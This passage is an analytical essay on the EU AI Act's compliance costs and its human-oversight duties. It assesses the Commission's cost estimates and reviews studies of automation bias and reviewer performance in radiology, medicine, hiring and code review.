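The number of clients matters as much as the number of staff. If the vendor of the ranking software has 50 employees and 500 clients, it can recover the first year's cost by charging each client about €430 to €640. With ten clients, it would have to charge each about €21,600 to €31,900, and a competitor that already had a quality management system could undercut it.

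The Commission's reassurance to small firms looks weak beside these estimates. It compared compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 with the average small or medium-sized firm's annual value added of €174,000. But the lowest estimate for a firm without a quality management system is more than €174,000. Using that average is somewhat unfair, because it includes shops and cafés that will never develop AI, but the comparison shows how much compliance costs depend on whether a firm already has such a system.

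However, Mueller overstates the lasting burden. He calculates that €400,000 would take about 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million, which implies annual profits of €1 million. But most of that cost falls in the first year. In later years the firm would pay about €71,400 a year, or 7% of those profits.

The €170,000 system cost is an assumption from 2021. A company that adapts an existing chatbot to rank CVs may spend far less on development and still have to write all the documents required of a provider. If it spent €20,000, the study's €10,780 for data, documentation and user information would raise its costs by more than half.

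### What the Commission added in 2025

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay and lighten parts of the Act. Its estimates of the savings, published in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), mostly combine the 2021 figures with new assumptions.

One proposal would simplify documentation for small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but are not yet large corporations. The Commission started from a cost of about €8,000 per system, the sum of the 2021 figures for documentation (€4,390) and user information (€3,627). It assumed simpler rules would cut this by a quarter, saving 1,250 companies €2,000 each, or €2.5 million a year in total.

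The number of companies appears to be wrong. The Commission counted 38,000 small mid-caps in the EU and assumed that 41% of them use AI, a third of those users also develop it, and 10% of those developers make high-risk AI. Those steps give about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million. Leaving out the 41% gives 1,267 companies, close to the Commission's figure, so the Commission may have skipped that step. The €8,000 is also the full cost, before any deduction for work that firms would do anyway. If the one-third deduction from 2021 still applies, each company would save about €1,300.

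A larger estimate concerns harmonised standards, most of which were late. Without them, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as compliance. The Commission estimated that this would raise costs by 34%. It applied the increase to its 2021 totals of €100 million to €500 million for compliance and €100 million for verification:

- low estimate: 34% of €200 million is €68 million a year;
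- high estimate: 34% of €600 million is €204 million a year.

The 34% figure comes from a September 2025 survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. Only 44 replied, nearly half of them with more than 750 employees, and they could choose which sections to answer. On the question about missing standards, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected them to rise by 50% to 80%, and 26.67% by 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure.

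Those answers average 34% only if the top group is counted as 80%, the other two groups as the midpoints of their ranges, and everyone who gave no figure as zero. Counting only the companies that gave a figure raises the average to about 57%, and the annual cost to between €113 million and €340 million. There were at most 44 replies, and the percentages fit only 15 or 30 respondents, so either nine or eighteen companies gave a figure. All of those figures were predictions.

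Most companies would probably find compliance harder without standards, but the survey can't show how much harder. The saving from postponing the duties until standards or other guidance exist would be temporary.

The Commission expected the biggest saving in the package, up to €223 million a year, to come from dropping companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI. It assumed that this duty costs an average firm €1,000. Some documentation duties cost very little. The Commission estimated that ending registration for systems that escape the high-risk label would save €148,500 a year across the EU, or €100 for each company affected.

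### Do the costs keep firms from using AI?

On average, the estimated costs are too small to hold back adoption much. The study estimated that high-risk compliance would cost €726 million in 2025, about 1% of the AI investment it forecast for that year. Mueller's prediction that investment would fall by almost 20% holds only if the duties cover nearly all AI.

The timing also doesn't support a simple account in which compliance costs caused Europe's low adoption. In 2021 the Commission already cited a McKinsey finding that the share of companies using AI at scale was 16% lower in the EU than in the United States, and Mueller put adoption at about 7% of non-financial businesses. The Eurostat figure that the Commission used in November 2025 was 13.5% of firms with ten or more employees. Mueller's and Eurostat's measures differ, so the increase is approximate, but adoption evidently grew while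 the Act was on its way. It might have grown faster without the Act, since firms can hold back when they expect a law.

Companies complain more about uncertainty than about the time paperwork takes. In the September 2025 survey, 75% of respondents named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge, and 52.5% named late standards. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% reported uncertainty about which rules applied to them, 12% a lack of resources, and 8% bureaucratic hurdles or duplication.

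Uncertainty can deter firms that the duties don't cover. A shop owner who wrongly thinks a stock-forecasting tool is high-risk may decide not to buy it, and the estimates above would not include that loss. But the Commission asked about difficulties with the Act, not about why firms don't use AI. A business that has no use for AI, or nobody who knows how to run it, would have had little reason to take part. The answers help identify which parts of the law cause trouble, but they can't show how much AI use the law prevents.

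The gap in AI use between large and small firms also has more than one possible explanation. In the Eurostat data, 41% of large companies use AI, three times the share for all firms with at least ten employees. Fixed compliance costs would produce a gap like this, but so would differences in money, data and skilled staff, and the gap existed before the duties applied.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology's capabilities. If they are right, a company may take years to benefit from AI even where no AI-specific law applies, because it has to retrain people and rearrange their work. That makes regulation less likely to be the main cause of slow adoption, but doesn't rule it out, because learning to comply is also an organisational change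 and takes up time from the same managers.

The GDPR is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. It took effect in May 2018, and a survey that the Commission cited in 2021 found that 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on it in the first year. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones before and after the law. The EU firms cut their data storage by 26% and processing by 15% relative to the American firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

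These large effects are good evidence that digital regulation has held back some innovation in Europe. However, the GDPR limits the use of personal data in almost every business, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply to perhaps a tenth of AI systems. Lawmakers may also have intended part of the fall in data storage, since the GDPR bars firms from keeping personal data they don't need. Neither study separates the effect of record-keeping or human intervention from that of the GDPR's other rules.

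The Commission argued in 2021 that the AI Act could also increase adoption, because customers would trust regulated products and developers would know the rules. It did not quantify this benefit, and delays in setting standards have so far undermined the promise of clear rules.

Compliance costs seem most likely to deter small developers of high-risk products. Some that Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid regulated AI altogether to escape the extra costs. The researchers also acknowledged that waiting for certification delays a product's launch, but they did not estimate the cost of the delay. A start-up with a single hiring tool, few clients and no quality management system could reasonably decide to build something else. Employers would then probably buy from a larger vendor, so Europe could lose some competition and new products even if just as many employers used AI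 to rank applicants.

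## What is gained and lost when a person must check every case?

The cost of checking every case grows with use because someone must review each decision, whereas the cost of a vendor's paperwork is fixed.

If a recruiter at the Irish retailer had the 195 hours a year that Renda and colleagues allowed for oversight, she could spend almost six minutes on each of 2,000 applications. With 20,000, she would have 35 seconds for each.

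Checking can also cancel the saving that justified buying the software. Suppose a recruiter needs six minutes to assess an application without help and five minutes to check the software's assessment properly. The retailer then saves one minute of the recruiter's time per application, and that saving has to cover the price of the software.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on six quantities. The table gives each an invented value:

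| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of the AI's outputs that are wrong | 2% |
| c | Share of those errors that the reviewer catches | 50% |
| H | Harm done by an error nobody catches | €1,000 |
| r | Cost of one review | €5 |
| f | Share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns | 1% |
| h | Harm done by wrongly overturning one | €200 |

Review pays when

e × c × H > r + (1 − e) × f × h

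The left side is the harm that review prevents in an average case, here 0.02 × 0.5 × €1,000 = €10. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes, here €5 + 0.98 × 0.01 × €200 = €6.96. Review therefore yields a net gain of €3.04 per case.

If the reviewer catches fewer than about 35% of errors, review costs more than the harm it prevents. Even if the reviewer catches half of them, review is no longer worth its cost once the AI improves enough that its error rate falls below about 1.4%. A legal duty to check every case could therefore be worthwhile when lawmakers adopt it but wasteful a few years later. Review remains worthwhile at lower error rates when each error does more harm. If an uncaught error does €10,000 of harm, the threshold drops to about 0.14%.

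The reviewer could instead check only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the riskiest tenth of cases contains 60% of the errors:

| Per 1,000 cases | No review | Review every case | Review the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors nobody catches | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 0 | About 10 | About 1 |
| Spending on reviews | €0 | €5,000 | €500 |
| Total cost, including harm | €20,000 | €16,960 | About €14,680 |

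Selective review raises the net gain from €3.04 to about €5.32 per case, averaged over all cases. Reviewing the other 900 cases as well would prevent €4,000 of harm but cost about €6,280. However, selective review leaves 14 people with an uncaught error instead of ten. It comes out ahead because the model adds up costs and benefits across everyone, but the higher total does little for the four extra people with uncaught errors.

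A company can review selectively only if it has a good way to find the risky cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and the researchers calculated how many low-confidence answers a person would have to review to reach a target reliability. Two systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the second in only 29.6%. The researchers assumed a success rate for the human reviewers, and a 76% target is very low for medical work. But the comparison shows that two systems with nearly the same error rate can need quite different amounts of supervision.

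The model also leaves out some of the main reasons people want human review. A vendor may build its software more carefully if it expects someone to check the results. Some applicants would object to a machine rejecting them even if the rejection was correct, and the model includes no harm in that case.

Rare catastrophic errors are hard to include in an estimate of a reviewer's value because nobody knows how often they happen. If one case in a million led to an error that did €50 million of harm, a reviewer who caught half of such errors would prevent an average of €25 of harm per case. Yet a company could easily process several hundred thousand cases without seeing such an error.

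Averages also hide errors concentrated in one group. If the software is wrong about 20% of applicants with career gaps and about 1% of everyone else, and applicants with gaps make up 5% of the total, they suffer about half of the errors. Checking their applications would be well worth it even if checking everyone's was not. But if people review only low-confidence decisions, they would miss these applicants whenever the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision.

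### When reviewers can't keep up

The catch rate is fixed in the model, but overworked reviewers are likely to check less carefully. Software companies have run into this problem because AI can write code much faster than people can read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. It roughly reached the goal after ten months.

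The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company filled much of the gap with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

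The total number of pull requests had tripled, so people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the pattern is what one would expect from people short of time.

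The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse. But it is weak evidence about the value of human review because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, reversals miss many defects and problems that appear slowly. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

This company was free to replace some of its human reviewers with AI. An employer or bank with a legal duty to review every case would have to hire more people, slow down or approve cases faster. Approving faster is the cheapest option, and it looks like compliance on paper.

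Focusing on the riskiest changes might help, but it is still uncommon. Only 13% of developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used AI to decide which pull requests to prioritise.

### Mammograms: from two readers to one

Breast screening offers much better evidence on selective review. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so hospitals can reduce their work without leaving any image unread.

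The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. On those scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after first looking at the mammogram without them.

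Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the results from two years of follow-up. Together, the two papers report:

| Result | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
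| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. There were 82 cancers between screenings with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* refers to "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure, and it did. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

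A radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial, but the AI group averaged 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 in the other group. The trial's results are strong evidence that most mammograms don't need a second radiologist when AI supports the first. No group had its mammograms cleared by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the first radiologist is needed.

Even a large cut in reading may save little time overall. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI throughout Norway's screening programme would save 3.3 years of full-time work annually, about 4.5% of the workload of radiologists at the country's breast centres. A reading takes a minute or less, but examining a woman whom the programme calls back takes about an hour. On the study's assumptions, the whole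 saving would disappear if the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to about 4.8%. In the Swedish trial, that share rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Hovda and colleagues did not consider removing both human readers, partly because European guidelines recommend two and partly because they understood the AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care. They add that oversight still needs to be defined, and that the definition might allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone. Article 14 of the Act doesn't necessarily require a person to read every image.

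### X-rays without a radiologist

UK law is more restrictive. Under the country's rules on medical radiation, a human must be the final signatory of every report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). An AI system therefore can't lawfully report an X-ray by itself, even if it finds nothing wrong. The company Oxipit already has a CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the EU, for software that reports normal X-rays by itself.

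One drawback of the rule is delay. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. While a radiologist confirms one patient's lungs are normal, a patient with cancer may be waiting in the same queue. The wage cost of a review does not include the harm from that wait.

A radiologist's report involves more than sorting images into normal and abnormal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. The radiologist's signature also establishes who is responsible for the report. Instructions for existing radiology software usually make the clinician who uses it responsible for the decision, which makes little sense if no clinician takes part. The UK has no established framework for deciding who would answer for an error in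 that case.

It is also unclear how much work such software could safely take over. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. On average, AI could clear 42.3% of X-rays without a radiologist, though the share ranged from 15% to 99.8%. It flagged an average of 97.8% of the abnormal X-rays. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

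According to Vasilev and colleagues, that share depends largely on whether a study covers screening of the general population or a group more likely to be ill, such as hospital patients. It also depends on how cautious the software is. In a Danish hospital study by Plesner and colleagues, AI flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Subramanian and colleagues tested software on about a million X-rays in India, and it cleared nearly all of them. The software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but these were so rare in this group that only about one in 1,000 of the cleared X-rays was abnormal.

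The largest claimed saving comes from Moscow, where AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 screening X-rays and cut costs by 43.7% over five months. Vasilev and colleagues ran that study themselves, and the results in their review look too good. Their review lists no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays and counts 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, although it puts the usual range at 1% to 20%. Both figures would make sense if the study counted every flagged X-ray as abnormal. The number of abnormal X-rays that the AI cleared is more informative. It was 290, or about one in 1,100 of all the X-rays it cleared.

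Suppose one in every 1,000 X-rays the software clears shows an abnormality it missed. Using the earlier invented figures for the reviewer, a radiologist's check would be worth its cost only if the average missed abnormality did more than about €14,000 of harm. Missing a lung cancer probably does far more harm than that, while missing an old scar may do none. Regulators therefore need to know which abnormalities the software misses, as well as how many, to decide whether a check is worthwhile.

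Vasilev and colleagues blame legal barriers for the shortage of real-world trials of autonomous X-ray reading. The rules make it hard to measure how much time autonomous reading would save, but hospitals can still test its accuracy by recording which X-rays the AI would have cleared while radiologists continue to read them all.

American hospital leaders are having the same dispute. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospital system, said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" once the rules allow it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

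Sánchez describes a trial in which AI did a narrower task, screening 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets set for the US Food and Drug Administration.

Nash and colleagues suggest that, if the UK changed its rule, radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that AI had cleared. This would also keep them in practice at recognising normal lungs. But the sample would have to be large. If one cleared X-ray in 1,000 is wrong, a hospital that rechecks 1,000 of them would find one error on average, even if its radiologists missed nothing. It would need to recheck many thousands to reliably detect a doubling of the error rate.

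## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch?

Human oversight duties assume that a person who sees an AI system's output will notice and correct its mistakes. The cost model above used an invented catch rate of 50% for reviewers. In experiments on doctors, the measured rate ranges from about 20% to about 67%.

Reviewers can trust a system too much, which is called automation bias, or too little. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, divides automation bias into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where the person follows bad advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is good.

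A recruiter at the Irish retailer makes an omission error if she overlooks a strong applicant the software left out of the top 100. She makes a commission error if she hires a weak one because the software ranked him third. She shows algorithm aversion if she ignores a sound ranking and picks people who remind her of herself.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found little in its legislative history to explain why. They also point out that the Act makes the company selling the system responsible for enabling overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, even though the bias arises in the office of the company using it, where the seller has no control over workloads or deadlines.

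### Cancers the software missed

A University of Nottingham team published an experiment on AI-assisted mammogram reading in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 mammograms without help and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the tool but only 39% with it.

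The tool's false alarms did much less damage than its misses. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. A reader can check a marked spot and dismiss it, but has no mark to check when the tool misses a tumour.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane blames the missed cancers on a narrower visual search. The eye-tracking data support this only weakly. For the cancers the tool had missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. That difference looks too small to explain a 32-point drop, so some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

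Hiring software invites the same kind of mistake, since nothing draws the recruiter's attention to the applicant in 1,200th place.

Radiologists resist some bad AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

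### Physicians and a chatbot's wrong diagnoses

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce automation bias. In the study, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

One group saw only ChatGPT's advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice was likely to be in each case. The traffic light was based on ratings from three AI models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. However, if the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green light could make wrong advice more convincing.

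A similar trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive either ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations or a version with errors in three of six cases. Physicians scored 84.9% with the ordinary advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three flawed cases, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points on average.

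About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI's advice, though they didn't have to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They were clearly still susceptible to flawed advice, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

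Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's opinion could therefore defer to it in much the same way.

### Recruiters and bankers who had been warned

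The closest experiment to the retailer's situation comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

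In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with a fair model and some with a generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. This finding is discouraging for a law that relies on overseers being aware of a problem.

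Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their decisions still picked up the AI's bias, even though they followed its advice too rarely to benefit from its accuracy.

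The incentives may have made discrimination more likely. The generic models were about 91% accurate and the fair ones about 85%, so a participant who cared only about money had some reason to prefer the discriminatory advice. Real employers can face the same incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

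### Older experiments

In an experiment at Peking University Third Hospital, published in 2023, 40 clinicians diagnosed 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help to automation bias, meaning that a clinician had been right alone but wrong after seeing the AI's wrong answer.

That is 132 of 290 errors. Without AI, the same clinicians had made about 1,020 errors, and they corrected 833 of them after seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The AI's diagnoses were right in about 91% of readings, so clinicians and AI together did better than either alone.

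When the AI was wrong, the study's clinicians still reached the right diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 77% for the same scans without AI. They wrongly overturned fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses. This catch rate and the rate of wrongful overturning are both better than the invented figures in the cost model. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the AI's confidence in each diagnosis, reading the patient's history, and studying examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand. In interviews afterwards, none of them believed the AI had ever misled them.

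Dratsch and colleagues found the same year that reviewers caught a much smaller share of errors. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experiment | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on the same cases without AI |
|---|---|---|
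| Knee scans, 40 clinicians | 67% | 77% |
| Cancers the AI missed, 10 readers | 39% | 71% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | Not measured |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | Not measured |

With the invented costs used earlier, reviewing every case is worth the cost only if the reviewer catches more than about 35% of errors. The inexperienced radiologists catch far less than that, while the knee clinicians catch well over it. A law that requires "a human" without specifying who or under what conditions could lead to either result.

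*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A trial that Sánchez reviews fits this pattern: physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

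This matters more as AI improves, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the system can easily lower its accuracy by intervening. But requiring the human and AI together to outperform either alone is a demanding standard for a safeguard. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this "synergy" and distinguish it from the lesser aims of taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worthwhile if she prevents rare, catastrophic errors.

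### When reviewers do catch errors

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from real work at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores the risk to children named in a call. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

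The screeners had information that the score left out, including the caller's allegations, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense. However, the researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the software should have displayed. The study therefore shows that screeners resisted wrong scores caused by a malfunction, which is easier than spotting a bad prediction from software that is working normally.

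One of the cheapest proposed remedies also aims to give reviewers independent information. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's, so they can compare the two. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial received similar instructions. Employers may resist this approach because it saves little time.

*Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the software's output affected the quality of their decisions. The recruiter with 35 seconds per application doesn't have time to verify it thoroughly.

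Explanations of an AI's output have done little to help reviewers catch its errors. *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Applied Radiology) reports an experiment in which physicians given wrong AI advice were right 23.6% or 26.1% of the time, depending on the kind of explanation that came with it. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* (AuntMinnieEurope) describes a 2023 experiment in which clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased model were 61.7% accurate. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explaining a wrong answer can make it more persuasive, so the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to interpret the output may do less than its drafters hoped.

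*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that a clinician can't meaningfully supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. These requirements are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveyed existing reviews and found that they mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well the remedies work. The child-welfare study supports giving reviewers independent information, and the traffic-light trial supports showing them how reliable each answer is. The case for regular feedback, which the recruiters and bankers asked for, still rests mostly on common sense.

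### Does oversight give false assurance?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the main critique of these duties from someone who wants more protection for the public. Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. On his account, the harm goes beyond a wasted salary, because promising that a person will check the results allows a government to adopt a flawed tool it would not dare use without human review. If the person can't check them, the promise has legitimised a tool that should have stayed out of use, and the official who signed off takes the blame for its errors.

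Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan.

In the knee-scan experiment and the child-welfare study, people caught a useful share of errors, which could suggest that Green was too pessimistic about reviewers. But these reviewers had good information and relevant expertise, and Green objects that policymakers take such conditions for granted.

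Gaube and colleagues share much of his concern, warning that poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they propose spreading oversight across several layers. One person reviews individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained, and compliance staff enforce the rules. For example, an analyst who sees that the software rejected nearly all applicants with career gaps has reason to suspect a fault that a recruiter would not suspect from a single rejection. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend regular monitoring of AI-assisted decisions for bias.

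Defenders of the AI Act can add that it doesn't rely on oversight alone, since the vendor must also test its software and document the data. These duties weaken the charge of legitimising bad tools, at least where vendors test properly, but they don't meet Green's demand for evidence. The Act requires "effective" oversight but doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, although there are ways to test them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. Green seems right that whoever relies on a reviewer as a safeguard should have to show that the reviewer catches errors.

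### Losing the skill to check

Even a capable reviewer may lose skill by using AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. Lawyers develop the feel for contracts they need to notice a missing clause by drafting them, and the software now does the drafting. The article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot.

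Sánchez's search found only one study that directly measured deskilling, by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. It covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

Differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software's prompt, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

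AI can still leave patients better off overall. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of those examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. If doctors become less skilled at working without AI, the harm comes when the software fails or is switched off, which is also when an overseer matters most.

The opinion article conflates people losing skills with AI surpassing them. It cites AI's rapid progress on science and programming tests as a sign of how urgent deskilling has become, but those results show AI overtaking people who may not have lost any skill. Practice without AI can help a radiologist keep her ability to read scans, but it can't help much if the software has become better at reading them than she ever was.

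Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. In an editorial on the Nottingham experiment, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing residents, according to AuntMinnie.

### From the laboratory to daily work

Most of these experiments contained far more AI errors than a workplace would. In the Nottingham test, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. If it missed 10% in ordinary screening, a 32-point drop in detection among those cancers would lower the overall rate by 3.2 points, and a gain of about 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset that. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that 12 radiologists in a 2025 experiment were more accurate with AI support than without it. The Swedish trial, in real screening, also found more cancers with AI. Both results are consistent with the Nottingham result, which concerned only the cases where the AI was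 wrong.

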